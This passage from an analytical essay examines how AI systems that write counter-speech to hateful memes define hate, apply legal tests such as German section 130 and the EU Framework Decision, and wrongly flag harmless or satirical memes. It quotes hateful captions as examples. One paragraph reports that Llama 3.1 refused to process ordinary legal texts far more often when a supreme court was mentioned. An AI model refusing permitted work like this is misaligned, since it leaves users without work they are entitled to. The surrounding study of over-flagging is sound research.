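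GPT-3.5-Turbo generated an objection every time. In one version, the reply criticized the meme for suggesting that men don't care about housework, which is nearly the opposite of what the caption says. The reply from the full process warned that such memes reinforce "gender stereotypes and biases" and contribute to a toxic culture, but it did not name any stereotype, so a man who had posted the meme innocently would not know what he had done wrong.

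The human annotator had a different objection. In the reference reply, the annotator criticises rigid ideas about "real men", but also says the meme dehumanises women by reducing them to sexual objects or to housework. Jha and colleagues explain that "dishwasher" is associated with women here and that both models missed this. On that reading, "dishwasher" is slang for a woman and "loads" is a sexual pun.

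The verdict depends on both the definition and the reading. Applied to this meme, the wording of three of the definitions points to these results:

| Definition | Read as a joke about housework | Read with "dishwasher" as slang for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's definition of hate | Not hateful, because it attacks nobody for their sex | Hateful, because it likens women to an appliance |
| The misogyny definition in PEST | Probably not misogynistic, unless it implies that dishes are women's work | Misogynistic, because it objectifies women |
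| MemeSense's labels | Possibly harmful, as stereotyping | Harmful under several labels |

Jha and colleagues' annotators followed a definition of cyberbullying from a 2008 study of secondary-school pupils rather than any of these, although the meme has no victim on the innocent reading.

The choice of definition matters most when the joke is read innocently. The narrow definition condemns the meme if "dishwasher" is slang for a woman, but only a broad rule against stereotypes condemns it if the word is meant literally. The systems generated replies that criticized stereotypes but missed the slang, so they applied the broad standard to the innocent reading.

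### Rude memes and intolerant memes

Herrmann and colleagues argue that a single "hateful" label mixes up tone and content. They separate incivility, a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, from intolerance, content that threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, segregation or violent speech. They draw on work by the communication scholar Patrícia Rossini, who found that people can be rude in a productive political argument, while intolerant speech attacks other people's rights or identities. For example, "This tax plan is bullshit" is uncivil but tolerant, while "Members of that faith would be happier in schools of their own" is polite but intolerant.

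The team relabelled 2,030 of Facebook's memes to test the distinction between incivility and intolerance. Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled the whole sample, using three types of incivility and nine of intolerance. They then met to align their interpretations, relabelled the memes on which the experts had disagreed, and settled the final labels by majority vote.

Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, and 31% were uncivil and intolerant. Another 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. Facebook's original labels matched the new intolerance labels in 89% of cases and the incivility labels in 80%, so the 2020 annotators had mostly responded to content. Of the 537 memes with vulgar material, 60% carried the original "hateful" label. A system that treated vulgarity as hate would have mislabeled the other 40% by Facebook's standard.

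Separating tone from content helps protect rude speech, but "intolerance" widens the definition of hate to include hostility to people because of their education or income and attempts to deny the legitimacy of opposing political views. Facebook's original "hateful" label applied to 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes, the same share as in the whole sample, so the label was essentially unrelated to this category. Herrmann and colleagues regard the choice of categories to moderate as a governance decision for each platform, and a platform that chose to answer political intolerance with counter-speech would be arguing with its users about politics.

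The annotators' disagreements show how much judgement the categories still require. Herrmann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of memes on which two annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two experts agreed on 90% of the intolerance labels, for a kappa of 0.78. The non-expert, who had the same definitions and training session, agreed with one expert on only 67% of the labels and with the other on 69%, for kappas of 0.37 and 0.42. Because a majority vote set each label, the non-expert could change a label only where the experts disagreed.

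Clear boundaries and more training can improve agreement between annotators. After several rounds of training, the three native Arabic speakers who labelled Kmainasi and colleagues' memes reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful. But a high score within one team shows that its members learned the same rule, which people elsewhere may not share. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study by Bui and colleagues (2025) in which annotators from five countries agreed on meme labels 74% of the time, while Americans and Indians agreed only 67% of the time. Indian researchers built MemeGuard, MemeSense and PEST, so an American user could reasonably dispute some of their labels.

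The new labels also changed the errors that models made. Herrmann and colleagues trained two open models to recognise either hate or intolerance, and checked each version against its own labels:

| Model and task | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, hate | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA, intolerance | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen, hate | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen, intolerance | 36% | 9% |

Herrmann and colleagues describe this as fewer misses "without a substantial increase in over-flagging". That is generous, since the share of harmless memes that LLaVA wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 9%. GPT-5.1, which they tested without extra training, had almost the same error rate on both tasks.

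The two sets of results also aren't fully comparable. A meme can be harmless under one set of labels and harmful under the other, so the two rows for each model count different mistakes. The prompts also differed. The hate prompt listed the protected characteristics but left out Facebook's explanation of what an attack is, while the intolerance prompt named prejudice, segregation and stereotyping.

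### Whether broad definitions catch coded hate

The best argument for a broad definition is that people who want to spread hate learn to avoid the words a narrow definition forbids. Van and Wu's example is another dishwasher meme, this one about converting the machine into a weed eater. When asked only whether the meme was hateful, GPT-4o called it "lighthearted and silly". Van and Wu count this as a failure, presumably because "dishwasher" again means a woman. A rule that covered only slurs and threats would also miss this meme.

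However, Facebook's definition already covers comparing people to things, so it applies once somebody understands the slang. Until then, a longer list of offences won't help. Another of Van and Wu's examples supports this. It shows a person making a positive gesture, with the caption "i'm down.. with that", apparently a pun on Down's syndrome. GPT-4o had the full UnHateMeme definition, which includes disability, but found no connection between the words and the picture and put the probability of hate at 0.0. Adding "vulgarity" to the definition would not have helped GPT-4o detect the pun, though newer models may well detect it.

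Herrmann and colleagues' figures suggest the same. Their closest proxy for coded hate is the 6% of memes, about 120, that were intolerant but polite. A rule against intolerance already covers those memes, if the system understands them. Extending the rule to rudeness would add about 260 rude but tolerant memes and no intolerant ones.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes a test that depends less on forbidden topics. A meme is hateful if it presupposes who is good and who is bad and also makes a false or misleading claim. The paper applies this test to the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The meme is hateful when the caption appears over a photograph of a white officer shaking hands with a Black child, because it then suggests that Black children are born criminals. The paper treats the same caption as a legitimate opinion when the picture shows police dealing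 with young offenders. A picture of a volcano "handing out baked potatoes" makes a false claim without judging anyone, so it is only dark humour.

This test catches coded hate without flagging crude jokes, but it has gaps. "They should all leave" makes no factual claim, so the test, read strictly, would not count it as hate, although Facebook's definition covers calls for exclusion. A cartoon of bankers as sharks expresses a judgment about a group and is literally false, so the test might class it as hate even though it is ordinary satire.

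The definitions still need some breadth, because without the word "indirect", Facebook's would miss many of the memes it was written for. But the same word allows a model to see a coded attack where there is none. The caption about the dishwasher, for example, can be a husband's boast or a sexist joke, depending on the page where it appears. None of the four systems gives its model information about who posted the meme, what else that person has posted or where the meme appeared, which a human reader would check first.

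## Legal definitions as a safeguard

Jha and colleagues propose legal rules as the remedy for vague definitions of hate. They don't explain how the law would constrain a system, but in the strictest version, the system would act only on memes that meet a legal definition of hate speech.

A legal definition has advantages over the ones in the prompts. Legislators debate and publish it, courts explain how it applies to particular cases, and people can look it up before they post. People who post memes had no say in MemeSense's 15 labels. Obermaier and colleagues also want policymakers to begin with a comprehensive, uniform legal definition of hate speech, but they note that no binding one exists yet. For now, what counts as hate speech depends on where someone posts.

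### Four legal tests

American law has no general offence of hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had been filmed at a rally insulting Black and Jewish people and talking of possible revenge against the government. Ohio's law punished mere advocacy, but the Court held that a state can punish a call for lawbreaking only if the crime is intended, imminent and likely. Threats and defamation have separate rules, which also don't depend on hatred.

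*Matal v. Tam* (2017) confirmed that speech demeaning a group is lawful. Simon Tam had named his Asian American rock band The Slants to reclaim a slur, and the trademark office refused to register the name because federal law barred disparaging trademarks. All eight justices who took part agreed that this bar violated the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, said that speech demeaning people for their race or religion is hateful but that the Constitution protects it. The case also shows that a rule against offensive words can restrict the people it is meant to protect.

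In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to turn hate speech law into a task for software. They excluded US law because it contains no ban on hate speech for a detector to apply.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects freedom of expression. It permits restrictions only if they are set out in law and necessary for certain aims, such as protecting public order or other people's rights. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that Article 20 cannot override its constitutional protection of speech.

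Article 20 doesn't explain when advocacy becomes incitement. In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which has six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent (carelessness is not enough), the content and form of the speech, the extent of its audience, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow.

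EU Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA obliges member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It expressly covers pictures. Member states may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also protect more groups. Developers who use this law need to read it carefully. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), a paper on detecting illegal posts, for example, says the decision came into force in 2024, but it did so in 2008.

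Section 130 of the German Criminal Code carries out the Framework Decision in Germany and extends its protection to "sections of the population". Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, breaks the offence in subsection 1, number 1, into three conditions:

$$\text{offence}=\text{attack}\land\text{protected target}\land\text{risk to public peace}$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", so all three conditions must hold. The attack can be incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. The target can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual who belongs to one of these. The post must also be suited to disturbing the public peace. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

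Von Cossel applies this to a post that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. Although the post contains a call for violence against a protected group, on von Cossel's reading it isn't an offence under this clause, because the majority of a country faces no realistic threat of exclusion and the public peace is therefore not at risk. A prosecutor might still have a case under subsection 2 of section 130, which covers the spreading of hateful content and has no public-peace condition.

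### One meme under four laws

Take the photograph of the crowded bus again, but with the caption "parasites always ride free". These are the likely results, though a court could disagree with any of them:

| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US law | Lawful | It calls for no immediate crime |
| Article 20 with the Rabat factors | Depends on the circumstances | An obscure account is unlikely to incite anyone; a party leader might, soon after attacks on the minority |
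| EU Framework Decision | Probably an offence, if the poster meant to stir up hatred | It likens a religious group to parasites |
| Section 130 | Probably an offence | It also targets a vulnerable minority, so it could disturb the public peace |

The closest guide to the two European results is Zufall and colleagues' set of examples, in which a comment calling Muslims parasites who live off hard-working Germans counts as inciting hatred. The original caption, "guess how many bought a ticket", is probably lawful under all four tests. German courts require incitement to go beyond rejection or contempt, and an insinuation about bus fares is unlikely to do that.

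The European results differ if the passengers are refugees instead of members of a religion. Zufall and colleagues read the Framework Decision as excluding "refugees" and "foreigners", because these words refer to no particular race, nationality or ethnic group, but German law covers refugees as a section of the population. The EU minimum also leaves out sex, sexual orientation and disability. When their software flagged a comment saying that gay men should be castrated and locked up as punishable, they therefore had to count this as an error. A system that followed the EU minimum exactly would not flag that comment or nearly any of the misogynist memes in the second PEST dataset.

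A platform also has to choose whose law to apply when someone in Ohio posts the meme and someone in Munich sees it. If it applies German law to everyone, Americans lose speech that their constitution protects. If it applies local law, it also applies bad local laws, an objection von Wyl attributes to Mchangama and Alkiviadou. Legal thresholds would then protect speech less in countries whose legislatures protect it less.

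### How little a strict threshold leaves to answer

A system that acts only on illegal memes cannot serve the main purpose of counter-speech, which is to answer hateful but legal posts.

The available figures suggest that little would be left. Zufall and colleagues' data included 425 German tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting. Only 0.9% of these, about four tweets, were punishable under the EU framework. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), a Canadian study by Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, law students compared 488 posts with eleven definitions from the criminal code, human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. They found that 22 posts (4.5%) violated at least one definition and marked another 28 as unclear, so they were unsure more often than they found a violation, even with the definitions in front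 of them.

Many of these posts were merely rude, so the figures don't show what share of hate speech is lawful. But a counter-speaker would want to answer some of the lawful posts. In one, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues classed this as discrimination but not hate speech in the legal sense. A reply explaining how lenders assess immigrants might do some good, but a strict legal threshold would rule it out.

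A reply is also least suitable for the few memes that remain. In the EU, platforms usually have to remove clearly illegal content once somebody reports it. Obermaier and colleagues explain that the large platforms that have signed the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech aim to process at least half of such reports within 24 hours. An illegal meme would therefore soon be gone, leaving nothing to reply to. In the United States, the Brandenburg test covers speech that is about to cause violence, which is the emergency in which Brandeis thought discussion came too late.

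A strict threshold would still have some narrow uses. A private warning that a meme may be a crime in Germany could save its author from prosecution, and a public reply could support the people it targets while a platform decides what to do. Neither use needs a system that replies to memes in large numbers.

Obermaier and colleagues want a uniform legal definition, and they also want replies to hate that is lawful. These aims are compatible only if the definition determines something other than which posts get replies, such as which posts are removed.

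### Limiting removal but leaving replies freer

The alternative is to match the threshold to the severity of the response. A system could block a meme or penalise its author only if the meme is illegal, but reply to lawful memes under a broader, published definition. The Rabat Plan takes a similar approach. It distinguishes between speech that should be a crime, speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and speech that justifies none of these but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect.

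Legal definitions work well as a safeguard for two versions of the bus meme. A system could reply to "guess how many bought a ticket" but not delete it. It could block "parasites always ride free" in Germany, while American users would see the meme with a reply underneath. Hateful but lawful memes would get a reply and stay online.

The legal threshold does much less for the family who posted the same photograph with the caption "off to my cousin's wedding". It stops the system from deleting their picture, but if the software misreads the post, they can still receive a public lecture about religious hatred. Replies therefore need their own standard. For example, a system could reply publicly only when it can identify the group under attack and explain the attack, and send anything less certain as a private message that the author can dismiss.

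Rewriting doesn't fit the scheme either. A platform has no right to speak for a meme's author, even if the meme is illegal, so every rewrite should require the author's consent.

A platform can also easily disguise a penalty as a reply. It might show the reply as a label and recommend the labelled meme to fewer people, or count each warning towards a suspension. Obermaier and colleagues observe that an AI tool's effect on the speaker's freedom of expression depends on how the tool interferes with the communication. Because a rule that regulates only "removal" would miss these cases, the rule has to cover anything that makes a meme harder to post or see, or that takes away its author's access to the platform.

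Automated replies must also obey the law. German law has three offences against personal honour, which Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) summarise in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*. They are insult (section 185), which usually concerns opinions; defamation (section 186), telling others a disparaging factual claim that cannot be proven true; and intentional defamation (section 187), knowingly spreading a false one. "This is a smear on a whole religion" is an opinion about a meme, but "You posted last month about riding home for free" is a factual claim about a person, and a language model could invent it. The bot's operator might then have to answer for the claim in court.

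With these changes, the alternative is the better of the two proposals because it keeps most of the value of counter-speech and reserves the harshest measures for illegal memes. Whether it can be enforced depends on who runs the system.

### Who is speaking

If a volunteer runs a bot that writes "This is a smear on a whole religion" under the original bus meme, the reply is the volunteer's own speech. The First Amendment restricts the government, so in the United States a private person may criticise any lawful meme, within the limits of defamation and harassment law and the platform's rules. A law that set the strict threshold, allowing replies only to illegal memes, would itself be a free-speech problem because it would restrict the volunteer's speech to shield the poster from criticism.

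A platform that runs the bot also has its own rights. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions. She also mentioned the warnings and commentary that platforms attach to posts, which are similar to automated replies.

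American platforms can therefore remove lawful memes if they wish, and a state that ordered them to remove only illegal ones would probably lose in court. Platforms can adopt the legal threshold as a policy and later drop it. This freedom is less certain for automated decisions. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a hypothetical platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what that means. She doubted that a person with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice in that case. MemeGuard, UnHateMeme and PEST all rely on a language model in roughly this way.

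A platform also takes on more legal risk by replying to a post than by deleting it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users write, but not for what the platforms write themselves. A reply from a platform's own model probably falls outside that protection, so the platform could be liable for a false accusation in the reply.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to take their users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms, to give reasons, and to hear appeals. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce certain risks that their services create. Obermaier and colleagues point out that this duty is an exception, because the law generally barely covers lawful but harmful content. The duty to reduce risks could give a platform a reason to run a counter-speech bot, but users' rights limit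 what the bot may do.

A government has the least freedom to act against a hateful meme. In the United States, it can express its own views, so a city could run a bot that defends its religious minorities, but it cannot delete a lawful meme because it dislikes the opinion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot get around this limit by coercing private companies into punishing speech for them. Even a reply can be coercive. "Your colleagues can see this account" sounds like a threat when a police department sends it. Governments that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must also meet the conditions in Article 19 before restricting expression.

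The legal threshold binds governments most firmly, and only they can imprison people. American platforms can choose whether to follow it, and imposing it on volunteers would be harmful. Anyone who wants to follow it still needs software that can tell legal memes from illegal ones.

### Early attempts to automate the legal decision

Zufall and colleagues first showed 156 invented German posts to public prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime. They invented the posts because the prosecutors would have been obliged to investigate any real ones that broke the law. The prosecutors agreed closely on which posts section 130 would cover, but laypeople who had only the text of the statute did not. Laypeople did better with a decision tree that separates whether a post addresses a protected group from whether it incites hatred or violence.

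The improvement had limits. Two laypeople applied the tree to the full set of about 1,000 posts, and a lawyer checked 101 of them. Agreement on whether a post was punishable, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.33 to 0.43. Agreement was fairly good on incitement to violence, but on incitement to hatred the two laypeople reached a kappa of 0.11, and one of them agreed with the lawyer no more than chance would predict. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. This suggests that a legal definition does not remove the need for judgement.

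The team then trained a language model called BERT on these posts. Two measures describe how well such a system works:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of illegal posts the system flags, $FP$ the number of lawful posts it flags, and $FN$ the number of illegal posts it misses. Low precision means that many of the flagged posts are lawful. BERT's precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.28, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the illegal posts. When the team trained separate models for the group and the conduct and combined them with the decision tree, recall rose to 0.43 but precision fell to 0.41.

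Luo and colleagues' experiments in 2023 used larger models. GPT-4 did best, but when it had to name the definitions a post violated and explain why, its precision averaged 0.44 across the eleven definitions. Its explanations were often poor. One post described women as objects that a man could buy again. The law students agreed that this promoted hatred, but GPT-4 also cited the Canadian offence of advocating genocide. A system that put this explanation in a reply would accuse someone of a far more serious crime than promoting hatred.

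### Newer models and fixed decision trees

More recent work shows that how the law is presented to a system matters a good deal. Von Cossel used a method called Rulemapping, in which a legal expert draws the conditions of an offence as a tree. The language model answers one narrow yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a post incites hatred, using notes from court decisions and legal commentaries. Ordinary software then combines the answers according to the tree, so the model cannot classify a post as illegal if one condition fails. The tree for section 130 took about three hours to build and another four or five to refine.

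Von Cossel tested this on 868 of Zufall and colleagues' posts. The three models that did best with the tree, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1, had a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89. Without the tree, no model's precision exceeded 0.49, even when the prompt contained the statute and detailed definitions. Von Cossel blames "scope drift", in which a model confuses what is morally offensive with what is illegal. For example, most models without the tree flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes just for mentioning it. German law bans Holocaust denial, but in a different subsection from the one the models had to apply.

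These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only the 868 posts on which both laypeople agreed and leave out the 132 harder ones. The lawyer's labels provide a tougher test on 102 posts, nine of them illegal. GPT-4o flagged 13 posts when it used the tree, including eight of the nine illegal ones. Given the same law in an ordinary prompt, it found all nine but also flagged 22 lawful posts. The tree helped, but five of its 13 flags were still wrong, and nine illegal posts are too few for a firm conclusion. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company that sells Rulemapping, so an outside team should repeat the test.

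The tree's results also depend on the model. With the same tree, GPT-5 mini found none of the nine illegal posts. A single wrong "no" on a required condition clears a post, and a cautious model gives many wrong answers of this kind. As von Cossel acknowledges, the method moves bias into the design of the tree and the choice of notes. But a lawyer can inspect those, which is harder with MemeSense's learned vectors.

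Gnadt and colleagues tested newer models on insult and defamation, using 3,263 German tweets, of which about 13% were criminally relevant. They compared prompts that only named the offences with prompts that led the model through six legal decisions. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the criminal and non-criminal tweets. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when given only the names of the offences and 0.716 when given the six steps and examples of similar tweets. Since the second prompt added both the steps and the examples, the result doesn't show which helped more.

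The best open model without extra training, Gemma-4 26B, found 74% of the criminally relevant tweets, but more than half of its flags were wrong. A smaller Gemma model that Gnadt and colleagues trained on labelled tweets found only 43%, but about 70% of its flags were correct. A platform that blocks illegal posts should prefer the smaller model because it wrongly flags fewer posts, though about three in ten blocked posts would still be lawful. The researchers recommend models like these only for sorting posts for human review.

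They also switched off the models' "thinking" modes, which let them reason at length before answering, so the results may understate what current systems can do. How much law to put in a prompt is unsettled. Gnadt and colleagues found that detailed legal steps usually helped, but they cite a 2025 study of section 130 by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, which found that models did better with more abstract legal information.

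Some models also refuse more often when the prompt mentions a legal setting. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 refused to process 3 of 30 real English legal texts, but 16 of 30 when the prompt included a reference to a supreme court. Two of the four models tested barely refused any, so developers can avoid the problem by choosing a different model.

German prosecutors usually pursue insult offences only if the victim asks them to. A bot that looked for insults and acted on them by itself would take away the victim's choice, even if it applied the legal definition correctly.

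### What a picture can't tell a system

All of these experiments used written posts. Memes are likely to be harder, because a system has to work out who the target is before it can apply any of the European tests. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports that its new detector for hateful memes and other current models still struggle with highly implicit memes, especially with identifying the target and its protected group. In the bus meme, the system would have to recognise the religion from a dress.

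Better image recognition would help with that, but most of what a court needs isn't in the image at all. The Rabat factors make this clear:

| Factor | What a court would need to know about "parasites always ride free" | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Whether people have recently attacked this minority | Nothing |
| Speaker | Whether a party leader or a schoolboy posted it | Nothing |
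| Intent | Whether the poster wanted to spread hatred or expose it | A hint at most |
| Content and form | What the words and the picture mean together | Most of what matters |
| Extent | How many people will see it | Nothing |
| Likelihood of harm | Whether violence could follow, and how soon | Very little |

Intent is especially difficult to judge because people copy memes for different reasons. An extremist might post the parasites meme to recruit followers, a teacher to discuss propaganda, and a member of the minority to show the abuse they face. Because the image is identical in each case, a system that analyzes only the image must treat all three people alike. The law would distinguish between them, so the system will be wrong about at least one, however good the model is.

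A meme's meaning can also change after the lawyers have written their notes. Herrmann and colleagues point out that memes reflect rapidly shifting symbols and formats. A decision tree that covers last year's coded insults may miss new ones, or flag an old symbol that people now use as a harmless joke.

A platform could probably improve the system's decisions about intent and audience by giving it more information, such as the text of the post, the author's follower count and their earlier posts. But this would mean examining people's past opinions whenever they share a joke, which is a considerable intrusion just to decide whether to send a reply. A system that warns users before they post would still lack some information, because nobody has seen the meme yet. It could only estimate how far the meme will spread and what it might cause.

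The legal answer to such uncertainty is to decide in the speaker's favour. Zufall and colleagues suggest treating irony and sarcasm as not punishable when their meaning is in doubt, and Gnadt and colleagues did the same with cases that their six steps couldn't settle. This rule is sensible for a system that can block memes, but it means that a hateful meme will often pass if its author could plausibly have been joking, and many hateful memes are written so that the author can claim to have been joking.

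## How lawful memes are flagged by mistake

A rule that favours the speaker in doubtful cases protects a lawful meme only if the system treats the case as doubtful. Researchers usually report how often a system is right overall, which doesn't show how many harmless memes it flags. The published figures for PEST are enough to work this out.

### What an accuracy of 80% hides

Rizwan and colleagues got their best result on Facebook's memes with GPT-4o and eight examples. It classified 80.26% of the 983 test memes correctly, which comes to 789. The test set had 485 hateful memes and 498 harmless ones. GPT-4o's intervention scores are based on 409 replies, and since only hateful memes have human replies to compare with, 409 should be the number of hateful memes that it flagged. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

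| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 409 | 76 | 485 |
| Harmless memes | 118 | 380 | 498 |
| All memes | 527 | 456 | 983 |

The paper doesn't print this table, but another of its scores supports it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, and the table gives

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\cdot 409}{2\cdot 409+118+76}+\frac{2\cdot 380}{2\cdot 380+118+76}\right)=0.8025$$

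The reported figure is 80.25%. The same method also reproduces GPT-4o's score without examples, so 409 is very probably the right number.

GPT-4o therefore flagged 118 of the 498 harmless memes, or 23.7%. PEST writes an intervention for every meme it flags, so about 22% of its interventions were replies to harmless memes. On the second set, which tests for misogyny, the same calculation gives 71 mistaken flags among 467 harmless memes, or 15%.

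Adding eight examples to the prompt mainly helped GPT-4o find more hateful memes. Without the examples, it missed 109 of the hateful Facebook memes and wrongly flagged 128 harmless ones. The examples prevented 33 of the misses but only 10 of the mistaken flags.

### Why most flags could be wrong

About half of the test memes were hateful, but on a real platform the base rate (the share of all memes that are hateful) is much lower. Suppose it is 1%, so that 100,000 memes include 1,000 hateful ones. At PEST's error rates, the system would correctly flag about 843 of these but also flag about 23,460 of the 99,000 harmless memes, so only 3.5% of its flags would be right.

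The general formula is

$$P(\text{hateful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $r$ is the share of hateful memes that the system flags (its recall), and $f$ is the share of harmless memes that it flags. When $b$ is small, $f$ matters most, because it applies to nearly every meme on the platform.

PEST would probably do better than this on ordinary memes, because most are easier to classify than those in the Facebook test set, which includes harmless near-copies designed to mislead detectors. If PEST flagged only 1% of harmless memes, it would make 990 mistaken flags, and about 46% of its flags would be right. For 90% of its flags to be right, it could flag at most about 0.1% of harmless memes.

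The base rate also depends on where the system is used. Two-thirds of the test memes in *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) are hateful. The team behind it, which includes three of PEST's developers, chose this mix and argues that moderation queues look similar, because automatic filters have already removed most harmless posts. In such a queue, about 88% of PEST's flags would be right at the same error rates. That figure is probably too high, since the harmless memes left in the queue are the ones that look hateful.

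Mistaken flags are hardest to avoid in PEST's intended use, which is warning people before they post. The system has to check every meme, with no earlier filter or user reports, so hateful memes make up a smaller share of what it checks than in any other use.

### Tests that contain no harmless memes

Nobody can make these calculations for MemeGuard or MemeSense, because their test sets contained no harmless memes. A version that sent a rebuke to everyone who posted a meme would have received the same scores.

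Newer tests repeat this design. *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models by how well they explain the harm in a meme. Every meme comes from the harmful part of an existing collection, and models are instructed to "analyze the meme's potential risks". One example shows Donald Trump questioning official advice on masks with an absurd excuse. Chen and colleagues note that policy experts may see a harmful politicisation of public health where other viewers see a joke. But a model that called the meme a harmless joke would probably lose, because the judges reward answers that identify risks.

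This is a reasonable way to compare explanations of harmful memes, but it becomes a problem when developers use the same kind of prompt in a system that replies to people. A question such as "What hate does this meme spread?" presupposes that the meme is hateful, so the model only has to fill in the details. For example, FLAN-T5's first reply to the dishwasher meme described it as light-hearted. After the researchers added answers to their questions about bias and hate, the model generated a reply that accused the meme of spreading a stereotype. This is one meme, and the researchers were not testing the effect of loaded questions, but they changed little else between the two replies.

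PEST's prompt is fairer because it lets the model answer "non-hateful". GPT-4o still flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless memes, so a neutral prompt is necessary but does not prevent false flags by itself. A first test of MemeGuard would take little work, since its developers could use the harmless memes they left out.

### Memes that use hateful material for another purpose

Harmless memes are especially likely to be flagged by mistake when they include something hateful in order to mock or condemn it.

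*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mistake using posts that combine a picture and a text, with separate labels for the picture, the text and the combination. One group consists of harmless posts in which either the picture or the text looks hateful by itself but the other part cancels the hateful meaning, as when someone answers a slur. GPT-5 classified only 51% of these posts correctly, and GPT-4o only 39%. AI models wrote many of the captions, so real posts may be easier or harder to classify.

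Bhaskar and colleagues found the same weakness with memes. They took 500 meme templates and made ten versions of each, changing only the group mentioned. A third of the resulting 5,000 memes are harmless, some of them counter-speech or ironic praise. Even with 32 examples in its prompt, the open model Qwen-3 correctly classified only 24% to 36% of the memes in the category for harmless contrast and counter-speech. GPT-5-mini also tended to flag counter-speech. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that words associated with hate, when they appear next to a group's name, influence the models more than the meme's message about that group.

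This error defeats the purpose of automated counter-speech. Suppose a woman on the crowded bus reposts "parasites always ride free" with the words "someone sent this to my mother" printed across it. She is objecting to the meme, which is what the system is supposed to do, but the system might publicly rebuke her for it.

A meme can be flagged by mistake because it names a group, even when nothing else in it is hostile. The largest cluster of mistaken flags in Bhaskar and colleagues' analysis involved erratic fonts and capitals. A typical caption describes a group as being "in full ass Sunday mode", a joke about laziness that could apply to anyone. People who joke about their own community name it often, so they may receive a disproportionate share of these flags.

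### The "two buttons" meme

Satire causes similar problems for people. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating man can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the man's face. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

One moderator thought the meme broke Facebook's rule on hate speech, and another thought it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the cruel and insensitive content rule. When the user appealed, the company upheld the removal under the hate speech rule without telling the user it had switched rules.

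The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's decisions, overturned the removal in *"Two Buttons" Meme* (2021). The majority read the meme as satire of the Turkish government for both denying the Armenian genocide and justifying what happened to the Armenians, two positions that contradict each other. A minority thought the user's intention was not clear enough and would have left the meme offline.

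People made this mistake, so the case is not evidence of any program's error rate, but it does show that a program would have to recognize satire. The text on the second button, read alone, justifies killing members of an ethnic group. A model that followed UnHateMeme's rule about text that is hateful on its own would therefore have to flag the meme. An automated reply might then explain to the user that denying a genocide is hurtful, even though the user posted the meme to make that point.

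### Reclaimed words, dialect and politics

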